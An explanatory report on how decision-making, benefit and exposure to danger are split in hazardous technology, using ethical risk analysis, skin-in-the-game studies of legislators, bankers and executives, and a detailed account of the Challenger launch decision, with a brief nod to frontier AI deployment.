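# Who decides and who is exposed: engineers, executives and operators in hazardous technology and frontier AI

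## The roles in a risky decision: deciding, gaining, being exposed and knowing

In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching Challenger. Managers at the company and at NASA approved the launch, and all seven astronauts aboard died.

The people who made that decision were not the people it could kill, and some of those with the best evidence about the danger had no power to stop it. This arrangement is common in hazardous technology. A utility's board approves a reactor that the towns downwind live with, and an office ashore sets the schedule for an oil rig at sea. These are examples of a risk split, in which the decision-makers and the risk-exposed are different people. Philosophers, engineers and economists disagree about how much the split matters and what to do about it. The same questions now come up about frontier AI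 developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a few people there decide whether to deploy a model and a catastrophe could reach far beyond them.

### Three roles and seven questions

Much of the vocabulary comes from a model that the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson published in 2007, which sorts the people around a risky decision into three roles. The risk-exposed are those who would be harmed if the technology failed. The decision-maker is the person or body whose approval lets it go ahead. A beneficiary is anyone who gains if it goes ahead and works. A conventional risk analysis estimates probabilities and severities, and it can be correct about both while leaving out who imposes the danger on whom and who benefits.

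Taking the roles in pairs gives seven questions. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, list them, and in slightly different words they are:

1. How far do the risk-exposed themselves gain from the exposure?
2. Do the risks and the benefits fall fairly?
3. If they do not, could redistribution or compensation reduce the unfairness?
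4. How much of the decision lies with the people who run the risk?
5. Can the risk-exposed get hold of all the relevant information?
6. Do the risk-exposed include people whom nobody can inform or consult?
7. Does the decision-maker profit from danger to others?

Questions 1 to 3 concern the exposed and the beneficiaries, questions 4 to 6 concern the exposed and the decision-makers, and question 7 concerns the decision-makers and the beneficiaries.

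Some of these questions are harder to answer than they look. Compensation can resemble a bribe, so Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand also consider payment in kind. They count information as relevant if knowing it would change what a person does. When the harm lasts, the answer to question 6 always includes people not yet born. Hermansson and Hansson leave open what "fairly" means in question 2, so two analysts with different theories of justice can answer it differently.

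None of the seven questions requires a probability, which makes them useful for new technology that lacks good failure statistics. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand apply them to small modular reactors, which a manufacturer builds in a factory and may ship to another country. One of their examples is Indonesia, which has no commercial nuclear plant and is considering, among other options, an unprecedented project to build a molten-salt reactor from a company based in Singapore. By their account, the decision to introduce such reactors there came mainly from discussions between policymakers and manufacturers. The answer to question 4 is therefore poor for the people who would live beside the plant, whatever the accident rate.

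Hansson (2018) later turned the model into a procedure in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*. The analyst first places everyone concerned in the roles, then looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles, and then deliberates about individual risks and benefits, their distribution, rights and power. Hansson intends the procedure to supplement a traditional risk analysis. He calls the roles "distinct but compatible", meaning that one person can hold two or all three.

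Three overlapping roles make seven combinations. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) reports which combinations Hansson's method identifies as a concern. The table shows the paper's account alongside an invented example of a chemical plant.

| Decides | Gains | Exposed | At the chemical plant | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | no | The owner, who lives in another city | Problematic |
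| no | no | yes | A neighbour with no tie to the plant | Problematic |
| no | yes | no | A distant customer who buys the product cheaply | Needs scrutiny |
| no | yes | yes | A worker on the site | Needs scrutiny |
| yes | no | no | A licensing official in the capital | – |
| yes | no | yes | A town councillor who votes on the permit and lives downwind | – |
| yes | yes | yes | An owner who lives on the site | – |

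The absent owner has a reason to take risks that the people bearing them would refuse, and those people have no way to influence him. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else bears the loss. The term applies even if the owner could lose something, as long as his possible loss is small compared with his power and his gain. The neighbour is exposed to a danger that others imposed and has no recourse. The worker's wages may well outweigh the danger, but other people still made the decision. If the wages are low and the worst accident is very bad, he is not much better off than the neighbour.

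Ishmaev and colleagues applied the scheme to rollups, services that process transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and post compressed records back to it. The operators collect fees and control the software, while the users have their money in it. In a snapshot of 129 projects from July 2025, 111 (86%) allowed instant changes to the contracts, which left users no time to withdraw before a change they disliked. In 65 projects, withdrawals would freeze if a short list of approved operators failed. But hardly any of the 32 incidents recorded between June 2022 and August 2025 involved abuse of instant upgrades, and 19 were halts, outages or slowdowns of the component that orders transactions.

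Ishmaev and colleagues still give the upgrade power high priority because a single bad upgrade could do great harm. This priority reflects a judgement about roles rather than a finding about accidents. A sceptic could fairly reply that having so few upgrade disasters in three years is some evidence that operators have other reasons to behave well, such as their reputation.

### What a person stands to lose

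A person's exposure is what they stand to lose in an accident. It comes in several kinds, which are hard to convert into one another. Physical exposure is the risk of death, injury or illness. Financial exposure is the risk of losing wages, savings in shares or the value of a house. Legal exposure is the risk of a lawsuit, a fine or prison, and it depends on whether a court can trace the harm to somebody. Reputational exposure is the risk of losing standing, and it depends on whether the public finds out. An executive who stakes his fortune and reputation on a launch is exposed, but he doesn't risk death or injury as the crew does, so saying that he "shares the risk" means little without specifying which risk.

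People at very different distances from the decision can also be physically exposed. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are built into technologies that are complex and whose parts affect one another quickly. He distinguished four classes of victim, which Ohio University's *Book Review* of the work quotes as operators, passengers, innocent bystanders and future generations. A slide by CAIDA, an internet research centre, lists them as operators, users, system outsiders and future people, with the unborn child as one example of the last.

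Victims further down the list had less to do with the choice. Operators took the job and can sometimes act in an emergency. Passengers bought a ticket, usually with a rough idea of the activity but no knowledge of the machine's condition. Bystanders did not choose to take part, and future people cannot be asked (question 6). The CAIDA slide also distinguishes active from passive risks. In a passive risk, such as flying as an airline passenger, safety is outside the user's control and someone else is generally making a profit. The deaths on Challenger were all among the crew, but a reactor accident can reach all four classes, so a remedy that works for a crew, such as putting the boss on board, may do much less to protect a town.

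### The informed party

Hermansson and Hansson's three-party model has no separate role for people who know about the danger. This report adds a fourth role, the informed party, for anyone who holds the technical evidence. Hermansson and Hansson come close to it with question 5, and Hansson treats experts, along with journalists, as a subsidiary role in the last step of his procedure. The informed party is a separate role here because it varies independently of the other three. For example, a test engineer may know about a crack but have no vote on the flight, no seat on it and no bonus that depends on it, while the chief executive may have a vote but never see the test report.

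The people who know about a risk and the people who decide whether to take it also tend to use different standards of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes between two errors, concluding that an effect exists when it does not and missing one that does. Scientists generally treat the first as worse, and they put the burden of proof on whoever claims the effect. When a serious defect is suspected in an aircraft engine, the second is worse, because it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off with a defective one. So an engineer can truthfully report that the data do not prove a defect, and a manager can misread this as a finding that the engine is safe and let the flight go ahead.

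Sometimes nobody fills the role of knowing. In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the reactor's coolant. The control panel had a light for that valve, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not that the valve had closed. According to Ohio University, four failures happened within the first thirteen seconds, and nobody could reasonably have expected the operators to be aware of any of them. The operators were in the building and at the controls, but that did not give them the evidence they needed to know what had failed.

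### The break-even probability

How exposure changes a decision is partly a matter of arithmetic. The standard rule in decision theory is to maximise expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add the results. Suppose a person gains *b* if a launch goes well and loses *l* in an accident, the accident has probability *p*, and calling the launch off is worth zero. On average, going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pl*. That is positive when

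(1 − *p*)*b* > *pl*

Adding *pb* to both sides gives *b* > *p*(*b* + *l*), and therefore

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *l*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the accident probability above which going ahead is no longer worthwhile for that person. This probability is close to *b*/*l* when the loss is far larger than the gain. The formula also applies to society as a whole if *b* and *l* include everyone's gains and losses.

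Take an invented launch with an accident risk of 1%:

| Whose reckoning | Gain | Loss | Break-even | Average result at 1% | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% | −101 | Stop |
| Manager on the ground | 10 | 200 | 4.8% | +7.9 | Go |
| The same manager, aboard | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | −90.1 | Stop |
| Aboard, with a larger gain | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.1% | +890 | Go |

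The manager on the ground knows the risk exactly and launches because he expects to gain from it, although the launch leaves society 101 units worse off on average. He would not launch if he were aboard, which is the argument for shared danger in its simplest form.

But the manager aboard stops too readily. If a better seal lowers the risk to 0.3%, society would gain about 40 units on average and should want the launch, but he would still expect to lose 20 and would refuse. At any risk between 0.1% and 0.5%, his exposure makes him more cautious than society would want.

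The last row shows the opposite error. The prospect of a fortune or a place in the history books can offset the danger. This man would die in the accident, yet he tolerates nearly twice the risk he accepted when he was safe on the ground.

The threshold in all four rows depends on the ratio of gain to loss. The manager aboard would have the same 0.5% threshold as society if his gain were 50. The manager on the ground would too if his gain stayed at 10 but an accident cost him 2,000 instead of 200, for instance through a fine. Putting the manager in physical danger is one rather crude way to set the ratio.

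A person acts on the *p* he believes, which may differ from the true one. If the manager aboard thinks the risk is 0.01% when it is really 1%, his estimate is a tenth of the highest risk he would accept, so he climbs in. His exposure gives him a motive to find out the true figure, but someone still has to know it, and he has to believe them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several serious objections to the rule behind the formula. The rule only approximately describes how people behave. A cautious person may value an even chance of 10 units at 3 instead of the 5 the formula gives, and would call off launches that are acceptable under the formula. As a moral guide, the rule also excludes some ordinary attitudes. If every death counts equally, it requires preferring a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die to a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies, because the first means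 fewer deaths on average (0.0005 against 0.001). Many people would still go to extra lengths to avoid the larger disaster.

The society row causes the most serious problem when one person decides on a risk and others are exposed to it, because it adds up everyone's losses without showing who bears them. A 1% risk that the manager takes himself counts the same as a 1% risk that he imposes on a crew, whether or not the crew agreed to it.

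### Three views of the split

One view is that the people who decide should share the danger, because those who would be hurt in an accident have a strong reason to examine the evidence carefully before approving anything. Others think knowledge and authority matter more than exposure, and would give the decision, or at least the power to halt it, to those who understand the hazard. A third view is that the people who could be harmed must have a say, even if the decision-maker is well informed and shares their danger.

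## The view that deciders should share the danger, and how it has been tested

The case for shared danger starts from moral hazard. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that no other method can replace the decision-maker's personal exposure as protection against rare disasters. They argue that monitoring, in which an auditor, regulator or customer checks the decision-maker's work and stops him when the danger is too high, fails for such disasters.

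### Why inspection misses rare losses

Some activities have fat tails, meaning that a single extreme event can be about as large as all the others combined. A long record without accidents is then weak evidence of safety, because the most important event may not have happened yet. Risk estimates calculated from models are not much more reliable. According to Taleb and Sandis, a small error in a model can turn a one-in-a-million risk into a one-in-fifty risk, and they mention the Fukushima nuclear project as an example.

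An operator can exploit this. Suppose that he receives a share γ of any profit above a hurdle *K*. In period *i* he puts an amount *qᵢ* at risk and makes a return of *xᵢ* on each unit. In a slightly simplified form of Taleb and Sandis's notation, his total pay is

γ × Σ *qᵢ* max(*xᵢ* − *K*, 0)

The payments stop if his results fall below a set floor. The problem is the "max" term, under which he is paid when the return is above the hurdle but charged nothing when it is below, however large the shortfall.

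A hypothetical fund makes $1 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses $200 million in the other, for an average loss of about $1 million a year. A manager who takes 20% of the profits expects to earn about $200,000 a year, and he has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a loss. Investors will probably see a decade of steady profit and may well give him more money. If he also had to cover 20% of the losses, he would expect to lose about $200,000 a year and would have no reason to run the fund this way.

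The manager doesn't need to know the odds for this to work. Both sides may be unable to estimate the chance of a disaster, but the operator knows which disasters will not harm him. Taleb and Sandis see the same asymmetry in corporate pay. By their figures, US stock market investors lost up to $2 trillion between 2000 and 2010 compared with holding cash or Treasury bills, while managers received more than $400 billion.

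The favourite remedy of supporters of this view is about 3,800 years old. Under the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, a builder was to be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the house than the client or any inspector does, and he can easily hide cheap work in the foundations. The penalty gives him a reason to use that knowledge for the owner's benefit.

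Taleb and Sandis conclude that anyone whose action could harm others must be exposed to some damage from it. They call this rule necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. The damage doesn't have to match the harm in kind, as long as it is severe enough to deter, so a person can pay money instead of losing an eye or a life. Damage to reputation also counts, for instance when a surgeon's future patients can see his mistakes. But it doesn't deter people when they stand to gain more than they would lose, or when the harm comes so late that nobody can trace it. In some jobs people can share the danger directly. For example, Taleb and Sandis would have helicopter mechanics take random flights on the helicopters they maintain.

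Exposure also removes people who are sincerely mistaken about a risk. A bad driver eventually crashes and stops endangering others, and a bad forecaster who bets his own money goes broke. Incentives would not have corrected either of them, because neither knew he was bad. Removing people this way suits roads and markets, where everyone else can carry on after one failure. It is much less useful against an accident that could destroy a city, because the bad decision-maker would be removed only after the harm.

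### When the loss falls on the decider's family or fortune

Taleb and Sandis endorse a proposal by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that legislators who vote for war should subject themselves or their own kin to the draft. The United States came fairly close to this in the twentieth century, when Congress voted repeatedly on conscription and members with draft-age sons cast about a quarter of the votes. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller collected the votes and family records for *No Kin In The Game* (2017).

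They found 248 roll-call votes on the draft between 1917 and 1974, spanning both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They could establish which side favoured conscription in 140 of these, often from newspaper reports of the week. They then used census records, obituaries and biographies to trace the children of nearly all 2,287 legislators. Their main analysis uses 103 of the votes to compare members who had a son of draft age with members who had a daughter of the same age. The sex of a child is close to random, so the two groups should vote alike unless having a son who could be drafted affects the vote.

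Members with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56% of the time, against 63% for members who had only draft-age daughters. McGuirk and colleagues made several further comparisons:

| Comparison | Support for conscription |
| --- | --- |
| Draft-age son against draft-age daughter, adjusted for family size | 7 to 11 points lower |
| The same legislator, as children move into or out of the draft ages | 6 to 11 points lower with an exposed son |
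| Only son just over the upper age limit, against just under it | 18.8 points higher |
| Only daughter just over the limit, against just under it | No difference |
| The same legislator, a year after the youngest son became too old | About 12.5 points higher |

For comparison, belonging to the president's party was associated with an 11-point rise in support. The first figure in the table probably understates the effect, because a member with a draft-age daughter might have a son-in-law who could be drafted.

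The last row shows that legislators' support for the draft recovered quickly once their sons were too old to serve. This helps to separate two explanations. A legislator whose son might have to fight may want to protect him. He may also read up on the war, talk to other families and become better informed about the burdens of conscription. He would still have that knowledge after his son became too old, so the quick recovery suggests that the wish to protect a son mattered more. The estimate for the first year is only marginally significant, but the estimate for the third year is firmer and about the same size. On votes unrelated to the draft, members with exposed sons were no less hawkish than the others.

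McGuirk and colleagues call the motive self-interest, but the person in danger was the son, so the study cannot separate a legislator's concern for himself from his love for his child. It does separate the effect of a private loss from the effects of information and ideology, and the argument for shared danger rests mostly on that effect. Some people would risk their own life more readily than their child's, so danger to themselves alone might affect their decisions less. Part of the private loss wasn't danger, since a family could use effort and favours to get a son into the National Guard instead.

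The danger was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man who served had a 1.2% chance of dying, and that a man registered for the draft had a 0.2% chance of being killed in battle. They still calculate that if every member of Congress had had a son at risk, 30 of the 88 votes that went in favor of conscription would have gone the other way, including one on a Senate attempt in 1970 to effectively end the draft. This is an extrapolation, and such a Congress might have written more exemptions instead of voting conscription down.

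The risk of losing their own households' money seems to have made bankers more careful too. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Bankers could therefore lose different amounts if their banks failed, depending on when they had married.

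Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital and took longer to recognise losses. They made more risky and fraudulent loans, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Bankers who married later may have been younger, but youth would not obviously explain that pattern. Affection for the victims doesn't explain it either, nor does better information about borrowers, which a wedding date didn't provide. Of all the studies here, this one comes closest to isolating the decision-maker's own exposure, although that exposure was financial.

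Evidence from Missouri is less clear. Before the Great Depression, shareholders in many American banks had double liability: if the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Does More “Skin in the Game” Mitigate Bank Risk-Taking?*, compared Missouri's national banks, whose shareholders had double liability in 1928, with its state banks, whose shareholders did not. The national banks held more cash, which protects against runs, but less capital, which protects against losses.

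Some of the state banks faced a stricter capital rule, which accounts for part of the difference. When Anderson and colleagues compared only banks under the same rule, the gap in capital narrowed but remained, and the gap in cash grew. They call their reading of the evidence tentative. The liability in Missouri fell on shareholders, some of whom may have had little to do with the lending, whereas the New England study covered the people who ran the banks.

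### Attachment and oversight

*CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies*, a study in *Management Science*, finds that factories pollute about 30% less near their chief executives' hometowns. It also finds that places with more of these hometown plants have better environmental conditions and healthier residents. At first sight, this is good evidence for the view that deciders should share the danger, since executives seem to protect the towns they come from.

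The study's design provides strong evidence about who causes the difference. An earlier version, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies*, used the toxic-release reports that American plants filed with the Environmental Protection Agency between 1992 and 2019. It compared plants belonging to the same company in the same year, so differences between companies in overall cleanliness could not explain the result. When a company replaced its chief executive with someone from another state, pollution fell at plants in the new executive's home state and rose at plants in the previous executive's. This version estimated a smaller difference than the later one, 20% less pollution per unit of production.

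However, the chief executive may never breathe the air near the plant. The earlier version of the study counted a plant as local if it was in the executive's home state or within 100 miles of the home county, and many executives presumably live elsewhere. It attributes the effect to people's attachment to the place they come from and their wish to keep a good name there. The study therefore measures the effect of affection for the people exposed, mixed with some concern for reputation, and doesn't isolate the effect of physical danger to the decision-maker.

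The earlier version also contains evidence that giving executives more shares to make them more careful could work against the people who live with their company's pollution. In 2003 the United States cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%, which brought the interests of executives with large shareholdings closer to those of other shareholders. Toxic releases at these executives' hometown plants then rose relative to the same companies' other plants, apparently because the executives spent less on reducing pollution there.

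Executives can also improve a site by visiting it. Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2020), in *When the Boss Comes to Town*, studied what happened when a new airline route shortened the journey from a company's headquarters to one of its facilities. Penalties at the facility fell by 23.4% on average. The number of violations fell by only 2%, so managers seem to have concentrated on preventing the expensive ones.

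The researchers describe their method in a column for Strategic Finance magazine. They examined 1,165 companies with 21,268 violations between 2000 and 2017, mostly of workplace health and safety rules, and looked for cases where the one-way journey between headquarters and a plant became at least two hours shorter. In 2006, for example, US Airways introduced a direct flight between Philadelphia and Portland, Oregon, so the researchers could compare a Portland plant run from Philadelphia with the same company's plants in other cities, and with Portland plants that had their headquarters elsewhere.

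Monitoring explains the improvement better than shared danger does, because a manager who flies in for a day takes on hardly any of the danger that the workers face all year. The visitor may notice things that written reports leave out, and local staff may behave better when a visit is likely. Consistent with this, Heese and Pérez Cavazos found the effect mainly in companies with weak internal controls, and it shrank once broadband internet made remote supervision easier.

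Visits instead increased misconduct in companies under strong pressure to perform, perhaps because the visitors pushed for results. Heese and Pérez Cavazos inferred the visits from shorter journeys rather than observing them, and penalties reflect only the violations that a federal agency caught.

If living among the people exposed makes managers more careful, plants with distant headquarters should pollute more. *Do facilities with distant headquarters pollute more?* (2004) tested this on American chemical plants, using federal toxic-release data for 2000. Those with distant headquarters emitted more on average, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the amount of chemicals on site and other influences on emissions.

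The surrounding community mattered more. Plants with absent managers emitted significantly less where there were more associations, churches and informal meeting places, presumably because neighbours who can organise can put pressure on a plant. This supports giving exposed people a say more than it supports requiring managers to live nearby. The data cover only a single year, so towns with a strong civic life may also differ in ways that the adjustment missed.

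### Choosing for other people in the laboratory

Legislators and executives have many things at stake at once, but psychologists can remove most of these in a laboratory and test more directly whether people are careless with risks that fall on someone else. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference in risk-taking between people's choices for themselves and for others.

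Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) is a second meta-analysis of the same question. Some of the experiments it covers found a strong shift towards risk when people chose for others, and some found no shift. Across the two meta-analyses, the average difference between choices for oneself and choices for others is absent or very small.

Batteux and colleagues found that the results behind these averages varied with the subject of the choice and with whether the experimenters presented it as a gain or a loss. People accepted more risk for others than for themselves in choices about personal relationships, but less in medical choices.

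Choices about physical safety are the closest match to decisions about a launch or a reactor. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) starts from the idea that people follow social norms when they choose for someone else. They would therefore choose more boldly for others where risk-taking is admired, and more carefully where caution is. As the title suggests, people protect others more than themselves when the danger is physical, which is the reverse of moral hazard.

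These results weaken the case for shared danger less than they appear to, because a participant who chooses for someone else usually has no gain of his own to weigh against the other person's loss. The experiments still show that people don't become reckless merely because they are safe. Other experiments suggest that people take fewer risks for others when they feel responsible or have to account for their choice, and both can restrain a decision-maker without putting him in danger.

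### Too much caution and the wrong volunteers

Like the manager aboard the hypothetical launch, a decision-maker who shares the danger may refuse risks worth taking. The conscription study may include a real case. During the First World War, when the draft was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. Their sons may have led them to vote against what their constituents wanted.

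The study is strong evidence that exposure changes decisions, but much weaker evidence that it improves them. One of the votes it covers, held in 1941 before the United States entered the Second World War, was on extending draftees' service to 30 months. Having a 22-year-old son had no bearing on whether opposing that bill was right. McGuirk and colleagues conclude that leaders who don't bear the burdens of a conflict are more likely to support it, but in their model the son is a private interest that can pull a representative away from the voters.

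Taleb and Sandis can reply that their rule asks only for enough exposure to deter, which a fine or a forfeited bonus can provide. This seems sound, but it weakens the case for literally putting the boss on board, because a fine, unlike death, can be set at any level. A defender of shared danger can add that the two errors are not equally bad, because a company can reschedule a cancelled launch but cannot bring back a dead crew. This argument is good when waiting does little harm, but weaker for a medicine that patients need now or a country under threat of attack.

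The other worry is that sharing the danger could discourage cautious people from taking the job. Anderson and colleagues point out that the investors who choose to own a double-liability bank are likely to be the ones who mind risk least. Similarly, cautious engineers might not apply to be launch director if they had to fly on the rocket. Taleb and Sandis acknowledge a related problem, citing the economists Malmendier and Tate on overconfident chief executives who invest too much in their own companies and take more risk as a result.

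Their answer is that chief executives still have more to gain than to lose, and that people who misunderstand risk are more likely to ruin themselves. This is the filter again, and it doesn't protect the passengers of an overconfident captain. The evidence on New England bankers and members of Congress provides a better answer. The bankers' exposure varied with the date of a marriage law, and the legislators' with the sex of a child. In both groups, the more exposed people were more cautious.

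The answer is incomplete, though, because these people had not applied for a post that carried the danger. A permanent rule would also affect who applied, and studies of accidental exposure cannot measure that. Random assignment, as with the mechanics' test flights, only partly solves this problem, since a mechanic who doesn't want to fly can look for another job.

Putting deciders at risk may also make other people less careful. Anderson and colleagues suggest that depositors may watch a bank less closely if they know its owners are liable. Passengers may likewise ask fewer questions when the boss is travelling with them, as the chief executive was on the submersible Titan when it imploded in 2023.

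### A small chance of death against a very large gain

None of this research measures how a decision-maker weighs a small chance of his own death against a very large personal gain. The conscription study comes closest, but the danger it examined fell on a legislator's son, and the legislator usually had little to gain personally from the draft. Even there, exposure changed only about one vote in ten.

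The break-even formula implies that a person who faces a 0.2% risk of death should go ahead if he values success at more than about 1/500 of what he would lose by dying. Someone who expects a fortune might well value it above that threshold, though others might refuse any avoidable risk of death, whatever the reward.

The existing estimates don't show which reaction is more common among people who reach such positions. Extrapolating from the bankers' losses or the legislators' risks can't settle the question, because people may respond differently when their own lives are at stake. A direct test would need to compare decision-makers who expected the same large reward but were assigned by chance to be on board or on the ground.

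## The view that knowledge and authority matter more than exposure: Challenger and Columbia

Personal danger makes a decision-maker more careful only if he knows about the danger and can do something about it. People who put knowledge and authority ahead of exposure can point to Challenger. Two of the seven astronauts aboard had the power to stop the launch, but nobody had warned them of the danger. The engineers who knew about it were in Utah, physically safe and unable to stop the launch.

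The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, took testimony from most of the people involved and reported in June 1986.

### The seals before the last flight

The company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. At ignition, the gas pressure had to push the first ring into place within a fraction of a second. The joint also flexed, so the second ring might no longer seal if the first one failed late. In December 1982 NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a failure could kill the crew and that the design had no reliable backup.

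Engineers found damage or leakage at these joints only once during the first nine shuttle flights. The Rogers Commission counted erosion of the rings or gas leaking past them on more than half of the next sixteen flights, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. Nobody at NASA had plotted the trend. Wiley Bunn, who ran quality assurance at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the commission that once someone assembled the data, it "just jumps off the page at you".

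In 1985 a similar seal in the nozzle of one booster performed so badly that NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until somebody dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. The two most senior officials in the shuttle programme, Arnold Aldrich in Houston and Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters, did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Most of the problem reports still described the joint as having a backup.

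### The night of 27 January 1986

Crosswinds forced NASA to call off a launch on 27 January, and managers rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). At Thiokol's plant in Utah, engineer Robert Ebeling heard the forecast and called together several colleagues, including Roger Boisjoly, a member of the company's task force on the seals. They agreed that the boosters would be much colder than any that had flown. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, who set up a conference call with Marshall. McDonald asked that the engineers, not the programme managers, make the decision.

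After a first call at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall center, thought Thiokol wanted a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company had only raised questions. Lovingood suggested warning Aldrich, but Reinartz decided against it.

The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers based their case on a flight in January 1985, when the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the coldest on any flight until then. After that flight Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the two rings on both boosters, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the joint, evidently because hot gas had got past the first ring.

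Boisjoly compared a cold O-ring to a brick pushed into a crack and a warm one to a sponge. A cold ring would take longer to seal. In the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, the second ring could probably take over if the first one failed. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds this was no longer likely, and Boisjoly feared that the cold would delay sealing until then.

Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F (24°C), so cold couldn't be the only cause. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rings spring back.

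Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then gave the company's recommendation, which was not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

Mulloy disagreed, saying that a ring had sealed in time in two tests at 30°F (−1°C), although the tests used a rig and not a real joint. NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. Mulloy asked whether NASA would have to wait until April. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials later told the commission that the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

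Twenty-four successful flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If every flight had carried a 12% risk of disaster, NASA would have had about a 5% chance of completing all 24. The record was even weaker evidence about a launch at 26°F, because no shuttle had flown with its seals anywhere near that cold.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch, then asked for five minutes off the line.

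The private caucus lasted about half an hour and included about ten engineers and four managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said that they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them, but stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried again with photographs of the soot and also gave up. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching at any point.

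Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins decided among themselves without polling the engineers. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. Three years earlier, NASA had officially stopped counting on the second ring as a backup.

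Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He said Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. This burden of proof was the reverse of the rule for a suspect aircraft engine, and Thiokol's engineers had to argue under it with inconclusive data.

In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz during the break. He told them that he wouldn't want to stand before a board of inquiry and explain why he had approved a flight outside the conditions for which Thiokol had qualified the motor. He plainly felt the risk to his own reputation, but the prospect of an inquiry didn't sway Mulloy or Reinartz.

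At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

### Who never heard about the call

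Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in heavy seas, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy said afterwards that the seals were a matter for his own level of management and that Thiokol had resolved it. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the issue was closed. Lucas wasn't in the chain of command for the launch, and he didn't pass this on.

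Aldrich, Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. NASA's safety staff apparently had not known either. Nobody had thought to invite them to the call, and they were not on the team that managed the countdown. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Mulloy that if he, Kutyna, had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

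Before the launch, knowledge, power and danger were divided like this:

| People | Knew of the engineers' objection | Power over the launch | Aboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boisjoly, Thompson and other engineers | Yes | None | No |
| Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Wiggins | Yes | Could withhold Thiokol's approval | No |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Yes | Could refuse to clear the boosters or alert their superiors | No |
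| Lucas | In outline | Outside the launch chain | No |
| Aldrich, Moore and Thomas | No | Could stop the launch | No |
| Challenger's commander and pilot | No | Could say "no go" | Yes |

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas said he certainly wouldn't have. But this is easy to say after an accident, and the response to another warning from the same morning gives some reason to doubt it. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch pad could break loose and damage it. Its representatives told Aldrich they couldn't assure him it was safe to fly. NASA's own engineers thought the ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead with the launch.

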